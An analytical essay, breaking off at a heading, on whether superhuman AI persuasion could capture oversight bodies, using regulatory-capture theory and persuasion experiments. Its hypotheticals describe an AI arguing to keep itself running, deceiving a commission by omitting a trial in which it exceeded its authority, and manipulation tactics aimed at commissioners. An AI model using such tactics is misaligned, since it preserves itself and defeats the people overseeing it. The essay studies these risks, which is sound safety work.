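# Could superhuman AI persuasion capture the bodies meant to oversee it?

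## How persuasion could disable an institutional check

An oversight body, such as a legislative committee, regulator, court or company board, is a group of people with formal power to inspect, limit, approve or stop what another actor does. Their procedures differ, but all these bodies act through their members' decisions, which depend on what the members have read and heard and what they think of it. A regulator may have the legal power to close a factory, but the factory will stay open if the officials who hold that power believe it is safe.

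A powerful actor that wants to escape such a check can threaten the members, pay them or use force against them. It can also persuade them, changing what they believe, want or do through communication alone. Persuasion is lawful, and lobbyists, advocates and expert witnesses practise it every day. Oversight bodies could hardly work without it, since they learn much of what they know about an industry from the industry itself. The worry is that an AI system far better at persuasion than any human could use these lawful means, for itself or for whoever controls it, to win the decisions that matter. If it did, the body would still meet and vote but would no longer restrain anyone.

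Suppose a legislature sets up a nine-member commission to oversee AI developers. By law, the commission must suspend any AI system that poses a serious risk to the public, and suspension requires five votes. After a string of incidents, the commission opens a case against one developer's most capable system. Six members lean towards suspension and three lean against it. Anyone who wants to keep the system running only has to persuade two of those six not to vote for suspension, rather than win over the whole commission or the public.

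### What capture means

Research on how overseers come to serve those they oversee is much older than the concern about AI. Its best-known text is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler examined how relatively small groups, such as single industries, obtain favorable regulation. He argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. According to Stigler, an industry may seek cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, or official price-fixing. He argued that barriers often serve it better than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line to start since the board's creation in 1938.

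Stigler argues that voters put up with this because voting on every issue would be far too burdensome, so they leave decisions to representatives with wide discretion. Someone persuading officials would also be trying to influence how they use their discretion. But Stigler's theory is based on economic interest and political power, and persuasion has almost no part in it. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler's article doesn't contain the phrase "regulatory capture", although later writers came to identify the article with that idea.

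In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) thought that scholars and journalists had become much too quick to see capture everywhere. They define it more strictly, as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. They say that anyone alleging capture should offer a model of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn. The accuser should also show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it in the United States, but even there they call proof of the industry's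 causal role elusive.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation, or with a new agency and a new policy. Stigler mostly had in mind firms that use regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms make the rules or their enforcement weaker than the law intended. A developer could capture the nine-member commission in either way, by talking it into suspending a competitor's safe system or out of suspending a dangerous one.

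A strongly captured oversight body can be worse than none, because people who believe it is doing its job see no need for another. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the older it got, the more it would incline to the railroads' view of things. Carpenter and Moss rightly caution that the letter proves only what one interested observer predicted.

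Olney expected the commissioners to change their outlook, and did not mention bribes. The law professor James Kwak calls this process "cultural capture". In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) describes how regulators come to share an industry's assumptions and so serve its ends without any corruption. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people they see as having higher status, and people in their social networks. In the experiments he cites, such effects appear even when the grouping or the status is arbitrary. In one, players labelled "stars", supposedly for their score on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, received better offers in a bargaining game.

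Kwak's main example is American bank regulation before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the suit, the federal agency that supervised Citibank proposed a rule classing late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where the bank had placed its card business, applied to them. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the agency and ruled for Citibank, so the outlook of one oversight body determined the decision of another. In 2003 the same agency proposed two further rules to override state law and received more than 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the great majority opposed the rules, but the agency kept the core of the rules.

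How much of this applies to an AI persuader is an open question. A language model lacks the social ties that come from attending law school with a regulator or having children at the same school. It also cannot offer regulators jobs, as industry can. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. But a commissioner who consults an AI assistant every day could come to see it as an expert and, to some extent, as a familiar colleague. A company that uses AI can also still influence regulators through people.

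### Telling a captured body from a convinced one

A commission that sides with a developer ten times in a row may have fallen under the developer's influence, or the developer may have had a good case each time. A useful test has to distinguish these explanations without relying on the assumption that the developer is always wrong.

Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, admitted that the public interest is hard to define, and suggested looking for it in the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. The commission's statute exists to protect the public from dangerous systems, so the first question is whether its decisions, taken together, do so. But a commission can fail its purpose without being captured, through error or because its members sincerely hold a theory that turns out badly. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled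 that the hard part of his work was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Financial deregulation had respectable arguments behind it, and a bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad when regulators made it.

Whether a body has been captured or merely convinced depends on whether its decisions would hold up if its members knew what the persuader knew. Kwak reports a similar criterion from Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence, who say capture exists when self-interest leads regulators to policies that an informed public would not support. Persuasion can lead regulators to such policies without self-interest, and for a single commission, a panel of informed members can stand in for the public. By this test, a body is captured if it regularly decides in favour of the actor it oversees and against its own purpose, and if comparable members would have decided otherwise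 after seeing the evidence the persuader left out and hearing the best case for the other side.

Suppose the developer has its own AI system write the brief for the suspension hearing. All sixty of the brief's factual claims are true, including that errors have fallen for four quarters, that hospitals rely on the system, and that two foreign regulators have let it run. But the brief omits an internal trial in which the system exceeded its authority three times in a hundred. Two of the six members who favoured suspension change their minds, and the motion fails by four votes to five. It is hard to say whether the brief manipulated them, because manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and the brief contains no false sentence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the selective use of facts as its example of why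 there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

The test doesn't require drawing that line. It involves showing the omitted trial to a panel that has also read the brief. If the panel still votes against suspension, the sixty claims were enough to produce the decision, and the omission didn't change it. If it votes to suspend, the original decision depended on the members not knowing about the trial. One such decision is a mistake of a kind that human advocates also bring about, but a regular pattern of them is capture, even though every sentence in the briefs was true.

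In practice, the test is hard to run and will more often raise suspicion than settle the question. Members who have already voted will tend to defend their vote, so a fresh panel is the better judge. Somebody also has to know what the brief left out, and perhaps nobody does if the only reader of the developer's whole archive is the AI system that wrote the brief. Disclosure can even make matters worse. Kwak mentions what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture", in which interest groups exploit an agency's duty to consider all submissions and bury it in complex material. An AI system could produce such material in any quantity. Past decisions also seldom have a single cause. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, "completely" conceded the problem of proving that cultural influence, and not something else, had produced a given rule.

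### Who is doing the persuading

The persuader behind the brief could be a company, an official or a state using an AI system as its instrument. It could also be the system itself, pursuing an aim its makers never meant to give it, such as staying in operation.

The division follows a wider disagreement about advanced AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) contrasts a "dominance doctrine", on which the operators of a superintelligent system keep it under control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else, with an "extinction doctrine", on which humanity loses control of it. Institutional capture is a concern on either view, since a controlled system could argue for its owner's interests more persuasively than anyone else, and an uncontrolled one would have its own reasons to want the regulator to stay quiet.

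Who intends the deception affects what evidence the commission can find. A company that sets out to mislead the commission leaves a record of instructions and messages, employs people who may object, and has executives who can be questioned under oath. If the AI system itself has that aim, the developer's staff may believe the brief as sincerely as the commissioners do, and there is no human conspirator to find. The commission would have to examine the system for evidence of intent.

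The persuasion may also be hard to recognize. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, argues that it will usually be in people's interest to trust what a very capable AI tells them, unlike a reluctant customer being worked on by a salesman. The question is whether they notice the few cases where they shouldn't trust it. A commissioner whose assistant has been right for two years has a good reason to rely on it on the morning of a vote. Such reliance seems to grow slowly, through steps that are each reasonable, until it is large.

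Persuasion could also disable a check without anyone intending it. In an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more worried about accidental AI persuasion than about intentional takeover, according to the summary in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Suppose all nine commissioners use the same assistant, and its training has accidentally left it slightly biased towards its maker. Carpenter and Moss would not call the result capture, because the industry did nothing on purpose. Requiring intent makes sense for scholars who have to assign responsibility, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether the check still works. By the test above, a commission that drifts in this way can end up as captured as any other.

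### Where the idea comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have. He had in mind a system that recruits human helpers, talks its keepers into releasing it, or persuades states and organisations to adopt a course of action. At the time, he treated persuasion as one tool of a machine that was already superhuman in general.

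*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) considered whether AI might become highly persuasive before it could plan over long horizons. Persuasion is easier to practise because feedback comes quickly. A developer can pay people to talk to a model and then ask them what they believe, and Barnes estimated that 100 million dollars would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations. Planning over months cannot be practised nearly as often. Barnes still had doubts, because evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers they have no reason to trust, and because deliberate attempts at extreme persuasion, such as the American MKUltra programme, had achieved little. Barnes put the chance that highly competent persuasion would be technically possible at least a year before long-horizon planning at 15 per cent, called the figure "very made-up", and guessed that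 the threat as a whole was perhaps a tenth the size of more standard failures to align AI with human aims. The essay predates ChatGPT and was mainly concerned with ideologies hardening across whole societies, so its numbers do not transfer to the narrower case of persuading a handful of officials.

Altman brought the idea to a much larger audience on 25 October 2023, when he wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have very strange outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which shows 3.7 million views. The post was a single sentence and gave no evidence, but the order of events it predicts matters for oversight because regulators and courts would face superhuman persuasion while they still had real decisions to make about AI.

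Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, comes closest to applying the idea to institutions. It lists persuasion among the capabilities that would help with a coup, along with weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and warns that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to all of them. One of its central points is that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and that a leader could remove this check by replacing soldiers and civil servants with loyal machines. Persuasion would weaken the same check without replacing anyone, by making officials less willing to refuse such orders.

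### The argument in five premises

None of these sources sets out the full path from a persuasive machine to a disabled institution. It needs five premises:

1. AI can out-persuade any human.
2. It can reach the people who matter.
3. Officials yield as survey participants do.
4. Swaying members turns the decision of the body.
5. The decision stands long enough to matter.

The first claim is about skill, and it means little unless it specifies the task and the size of the advantage. Here the task is to persuade commissioners, who expect advocacy, on a contested question about risk. The second claim is about access. Commissioners could decline to read anything an AI system wrote, but the same arguments might still reach them through counsel, staff, newspapers or their own assistants. The third claim assumes that experimental results apply to people in office. Unlike a participant in an online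 survey, a commissioner has a record to defend and advisers who check claims. However, a commissioner may also have less time for each question than one might expect.

Premise 4 concerns the voting rule and the members' starting positions. If six members favor suspension and five votes are required, the persuader can block it by changing two minds. If all nine favored it, the persuader would have to change five, and much would depend on whether one argument could sway many members together. Premise 5 concerns whether the decision lasts long enough for the persuader's purpose. A court may overturn it, the legislature may rewrite the statute, or the next incident may bring the case back. A company protecting its revenue needs the decision to last for years, while an AI system that could copy itself beyond reach might need only days.

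The route requires all five premises, so it is no more probable than the least probable of them. Multiplying five separate guesses would be misleading, though, because the premises support one another. A persuader skilled enough to satisfy the first could also persuade the staff who control access to the commissioners to let it through, and could later argue against reopening the case.

Premise 1 is also stronger than capture has required in the past. American bank regulators came to share the banks' view without superhuman persuasion. Barnes similarly argues that existing persuasion is limited mostly by the supply of personal attention, so an AI of ordinary skill could have a large effect if people spent enough time with it. A weaker premise might therefore be enough, namely that AI argues about as well as a good lobbyist and can attend to every member at once at almost no cost. But this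 would make premises 3 and 4 harder to satisfy, and the developer's critics could also buy cheap advocacy of ordinary quality. Forethought makes the same observation about coups, where different actors could keep each other in check if everyone had the relevant capabilities. Much of the danger in premise 1 therefore comes from one persuader being more capable than the rest.

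## What would make persuasion superhuman

The first premise, that AI can out-persuade any human, could mean several levels of skill, and persuasion is only one way to win a vote.

### Six ways to win one vote

Take one of the six commissioners who lean towards suspension, a former hospital manager. The developer wants her to vote against it.

The developer could persuade her with reasons. Its lawyers might show her records from hospitals that rely on the system and argue that a sudden shutdown would kill more people than the system's errors do. She can check the records and look for flaws in the argument. The developer could also deceive her by saying that its engineers have repaired a fault that is still there. Or it could manipulate her using only true statements. For example, her AI assistant might wait until she has sat through eleven hours of testimony, then remind her of a patient who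 died during a computer failure at her own hospital. The reminder would exploit her tiredness and guilt without giving her any information about the system.

Bribery, coercion and trade change the consequences of a commissioner's vote without changing her opinion of the system. The developer bribes her if it promises her a well-paid directorship, and coerces her if it threatens to publish her medical history. It trades if it offers, in an open hearing, to admit outside inspectors in return for dropping the suspension. The terms of that offer are public, and it benefits the people the commission serves rather than the commissioner. She might accept it while still thinking the system is dangerous.

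Investigators know how to look for a payment or a threatening message. But a commissioner who has changed her mind will truthfully swear that nobody paid or threatened her, whether or not the developer manipulated her.

In practice the methods mix. A free assistant that saves her two hours a day is both a benefit and a source of arguments. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, reports that in 1953 the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues listed the ability to offer incentives, such as money, among the things that make a communicator effective.

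*Artificial Influence* drops the usual requirement that a persuader intend to change someone's beliefs. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. He came to believe LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never meant it to convince him of that.

### Four grades of skill

"Superhuman" could describe any of these abilities:

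1. AI changes minds better than average people do.
2. AI beats expert persuaders in a matched conversation, with the same kind of audience, the same question and the same time.
3. AI plans influence over months and across many people better than professional teams do.
4. AI can reliably move almost anyone to almost any view.

To test persuasive skill in conversation, researchers randomly assign participants to talk with an AI system, with a person, or about something neutral, and measure their agreement with a claim before and after. The persuasive effect is the extra shift compared with the neutral group. Beating average people is weak evidence about experts, because a randomly recruited person may write badly or not care about winning. For a test against experts, researchers need to recruit people of proven skill and give them time to prepare and a reason to try. Hackenburg, Wagner and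 colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and their AI systems moved opinions further than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. But they note that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited. The persuaders and their audience were also strangers, as they note, so the experiments did not test the advantage of a lobbyist who has known a commissioner for fifteen years.

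Influencing people over months takes skills that a single chat never uses. The persuader has to choose whom to approach first, keep its stories consistent among people who talk to each other, and recover when an approach fails. Its effects also have to last, or it has to renew them. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

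A direct test of this ability would give AI systems and professional campaign firms comparable real objectives, such as getting the council of a professional association to change a rule, with equal budgets and the same six months. Each campaign yields only one result, so the test would need dozens of campaigns. The closest thing so far may be Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private. According to *Artificial Influence*, Cicero came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was a machine. It predicted each player's intentions and tailored its messages to them. Real campaigns lack the fixed rules and known list of players that Diplomacy has.

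An AI that plans well could run successful persuasion campaigns with only ordinary eloquence. For example, it could work out which two of six commissioners are wavering and which adviser each of them trusts. So even a long run of successes wouldn't show that it could win over a person someone else had picked.

To show that AI can move almost anyone to almost any view, a tester would have to choose both the people and the views at random, including people with strong reasons to resist and views with little evidence behind them. Nearly all of those people would then have to change their minds and still be acting on the new view weeks later. An average can't establish this, because a mean shift of 12 points could come from everyone moving 12 points or from 15 per cent of people moving 80 points while the rest stay put. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, only 48 per cent of those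 who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, and the debaters had picked the policies they expected to argue most persuasively.

### The dispute over a ceiling

How much more persuasive AI can become depends partly on whether persuasion has a ceiling, a level beyond which more skill brings no more success. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling, because two careful players always draw, while chess has a very high one.

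Suppose the best human team could win over 30 out of 100 officials like the former hospital manager. If a perfect persuader, who always found the best possible words, could win over only 35, no AI system could do much better than people, because the other 65 decisions would depend on firm commitments, outside events and luck. But if a perfect persuader could win over 80, people have been missing most of the influence that words can have. Nobody has measured how many officials a perfect persuader could win over, so both sides argue from indirect evidence.

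The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that persuasion has some limit but argues that there is no reason to place it at the human level. The most gifted person in a village of 100 is usually less gifted than the most gifted person in a city of a million, and someone who knew only the village would not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. This is a good reason not to assume that the best persuader so far is the best possible, but it doesn't show how much better a persuader could be.

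The more specific argument for a high ceiling comes from a reader's comment on the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*. The reader suggests that a persuader able to simulate its target accurately could try many arguments on the simulation and use whichever worked best. A system trying to persuade the commissioner might build a model of her from her past votes and speeches, write a thousand versions of a brief, and send the one to which the model responded most favourably. It could then use her reply to correct the model.

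The gain from this depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the true effects of the thousand briefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best brief will typically be about 3.2 points above average, so a persuader with a perfect model would gain that much. If the model also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of three points, the brief it ranks highest will usually be one it has overrated. It will predict a gain of about 10 points, but the real gain will be about one. *Artificial Influence* describes a similar failure in Diplomacy, where a program that had learned only from playing against itself did extremely badly among bots trained on human play. Persuasion experiments have so far found little gain from tailoring messages to individuals, which suggests that current models of particular people are crude.

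An AI system can also hold many conversations at once, and it never tires. Stamina made no visible difference in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, because the human persuaders did not get worse over a run of conversations, but it might matter more in a proceeding that lasts a year. Holding many conversations allows more attempts, though it doesn't make any one person easier to persuade. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that an AI seeking power could back many human allies and concentrate on those who make progress. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, twenty would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. With a small commission, though, the attempts would not be independent, since a clumsy approach to one member could put the others on guard.

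The case for a low ceiling on persuasion rests on people's long experience of others trying to change their minds. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier develops it in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that communication could only have evolved if listeners benefited from it on the whole, so people evolved ways of judging what others tell them. They compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. On his account, tired or distracted people tend to reject whatever doesn't fit their beliefs rather than become more gullible. Propaganda and demagogues succeed mainly by telling people what they were already inclined to accept. If Mercier is right, waiting until the commissioner is exhausted would probably make the assistant less persuasive.

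These defences may work less well against a machine. An assistant that has been right for two years passes the check on competence, and its interests are hard to see. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. But those participants were discussing public policy with a stranger and had little to lose by being wrong, whereas a commissioner has staff who can check claims.

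Both sides also appeal to evolution. The AI Futures Project says that life on the savannah put no particular pressure on people to make the best possible forecasts, and that it feels the same way about persuasion. The comparison is weak. Another commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* observes that winning allies and mates must have mattered a great deal, and expects AI to surpass people in mathematics long before persuasion. But evolution prepared people for face-to-face talk in small groups, and no ancestor had to resist an opponent who could read ten thousand pages overnight and argue from all of them.

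Those who expect a low ceiling also argue that feedback on real persuasion is slow and noisy. Suppose the nine commissioners decide four cases a year, casting 36 votes. To test whether a new approach raises its chance of winning a vote from 50 to 60 per cent, a developer would need about 385 votes with each approach by the usual statistical standards, or about 21 years of decisions. A system could learn much faster from the practice conversations that Barnes described, but it is unclear how much of that learning would carry over to an official who has months to think, colleagues to consult and a decision to defend.

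### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict a low ceiling. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they write that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that computers dominate chess because speed is decisive there, and that few real-world tasks are like that. They expect persuasion to have a large "irreducible error", meaning failures that no amount of skill could prevent, and they believe trained people are already close to that limit.

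Narayanan and Kapoor reject experiments in which participants lose nothing by changing their minds. They also reject one in which participants gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. To test their prediction, a researcher could give participants £500 to keep, then have persuaders try to talk them into giving it to a company they have no reason to help. The researcher would randomly assign each participant to an AI system or to a team of trained human persuaders with prepared material and search tools, and allow both the same amount of time. If the AI succeeded with 30 people in 100 and the human teams with 15, and similar gaps appeared in other tasks where participants stood to lose something, the prediction would be false.

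Some of the test's terms need to be settled in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a margin counts as "meaningfully", and they admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for people's limited patience, so the two sides could dispute a victory that came from outlasting the human team. The terms should also cover which tools the human team can use. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects to their related claim that AI is not more intelligent than people working with AI, on the grounds that any improvement in the AI then counts for the people as well. A persuasion test would have the same problem if the human team could consult the model it was competing against.

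The reply also calls the prediction "already being falsified". It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates, and it mentions suicides linked to chatbots. But the people in those debates were not trained persuaders, and participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The deaths are evidence that conversations with AI can contribute to terrible harm, but they don't show that AI is more persuasive than trained humans. Narayanan and Kapoor also never claimed that AI couldn't lead anyone to act against their own interest.

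Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to testing the prediction, since their debaters and canvassers were trained. However, the participants gave opinions on policy or donated from a £1 bonus to a charity, and the persuaders could not paste in prepared answers. The prediction still stands, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor had set persuasion apart from chess, yet the AI's lead over the debaters depended on speed and disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human message length and writing speed.

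In September 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Scott Alexander, one of the AI Futures Project's writers, in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They explained that irreducible error can change over time, and that advances in AI can improve people's performance as well as AI's by giving people better tools. Their explanation concerns forecasting, where they think fairly simple tools can achieve almost all the accuracy possible. They don't show that persuasion works the same way. In May 2026 they added in the newsletter that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology before causing harm with it. Slow adoption, which is central to their view of AI's economic effects, therefore gives little reassurance about persuasion, and their case there depends much more on a limit to how persuasive AI can be.

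Even if their prediction is entirely correct, the commission could still have very little protection. The former hospital manager doesn't give up her salary or savings by letting the system run, and patients and the wider public would bear most of the risk. A disaster could end her career, but it might come years later or never. The developer is asking her to do something closer to changing her opinion on a policy than to giving away £500, and AI has already done better than trained people at changing strangers' opinions on policy in text conversations.

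## How AI compares with human persuaders in experiments

The evidence that AI can outdo trained persuaders comes mainly from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first three measured persuasive effects on ten British policy proposals, using the method described earlier, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. The typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

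### AI against debaters and canvassers

The AI models faced five groups of human persuaders. The random laypeople were Prolific workers with no preparation. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 workers who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. Most of the debaters later came back for coaching and formed the fifth group. In every group except the random laypeople, the best persuader won £1,000.

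The table gives each group's persuasive effect and AI's lead over it, both in percentage points.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Three hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
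| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had competed for nine years on average, yet they moved opinions only about a point further than the best amateurs from the tournament, and that difference could be chance. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, four below AI's average of 13.9. These individual estimates are rough because each debater held fewer than 20 conversations in the first experiment. But if some of these people were better than AI, more of them should have scored higher than it did. Only three of 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, and chance alone would have produced about 16.

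AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Members of a specialist commission would know more than nearly all the participants, which is a weak reason to expect a smaller lead with them. AI also won over 48 per cent of participants who had opposed a proposal, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

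To try to narrow the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which again could be chance. Their deficit relative to AI conversations from the same experiment fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

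Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked much better. The debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

So AI's lead in these experiments came from live typed exchanges, where it could write faster than people. Speed would matter less in a written proceeding, where the developer's lawyers and their opponents have weeks to prepare submissions of any length. It would matter most if a commissioner questioned an AI system directly and received a full answer every few seconds.

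### Why earlier comparisons came out level

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The results suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. On average, AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09.

Their search ended in May 2025 and covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models may be more persuasive. But the tie also fits the result Hackenburg and colleagues got when they slowed the AI down. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message, and in five of those seven the message was under 200 words. Writing quickly gives an AI no advantage when people read only one short text.

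The results also varied widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain this with a statistical model in which AI did much better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. They warn that the model may be fitting chance patterns because the dataset is so small. Its estimates also rank GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

How far AI moves people depends heavily on the question. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the results. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada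 and Poland in 2025, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

The effects on Americans were small compared with those in the policy experiments, although the effect on Trump voters was about four times that of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Most Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump long before. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AFP that about one in 25 Americans changed their stated vote, compared with roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles, Vanguard reported. A commissioner who has spent a year publicly arguing that a system is dangerous is probably more like a committed American voter than someone with a mild opinion on an unfamiliar policy, while a new member hearing a first case might be more like the Canadians.

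### Packing a conversation with facts

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI was more persuasive than humans because it put more information into each conversation. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements per conversation. Unconstrained AI made about 37, and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in persuasive effect. After controlling for claim density, they could no longer detect a separate advantage for AI.

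Participants' ratings also suggest that the AI persuaded people more through arguments and information than through rapport. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well they felt understood by only about 7. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or attentive questions than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

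A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), had already tested ways of making AI more persuasive, with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political positions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the study with several universities and summarised it in *How do AI models persuade?* Telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values, gained less. The effect rose from about 8.3 points to almost 11, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Waldron reports that chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments became far less persuasive when they could not use facts.

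Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text, mattered even more. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Larger models were also more persuasive, but only modestly. AISI notes that two versions of one leading model, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than AISI's statistics would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power for the initial training. The same kind of post-training made a small, freely available model as persuasive as much larger ones, or more so. If that continues to hold, the developer in the commission's case would find it hard to keep a large lead in persuasion, because its critics could train a small model of their own.

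Personalisation, or tailoring a message to the individual, added less than one percentage point. This is evidence against the popular fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting private knowledge about them. It is weaker evidence for commissioners, because their public records reveal much more about them than a survey participant's answers do.

The claim-density account has weaknesses. The 89 per cent figure comes from 13 group averages, and averaging hides most of the variation between individual conversations. In the *Science* study, information density accounted for only about half of the explainable differences between models. Slowing the AI reduced the number of claims it made, but also shortened its messages and delayed its replies, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

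The debaters are a more specific problem for the account. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, so they must have gone from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters. Either the debaters had some other strength that made up for making fewer claims, or each claim matters less than the overall pattern suggests.

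AI made about 12 times as many claims as the uncoached debaters and led them by 6.0 points, or roughly 1.7 points for each doubling in the number of claims. If that rate held, gaining another 1.7 points would take about 74 claims in 14 minutes, or more than five a minute, which few people could take in. Future systems might find better arguments instead of more of them, but simply adding facts seems to help less and less.

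### True and false claims

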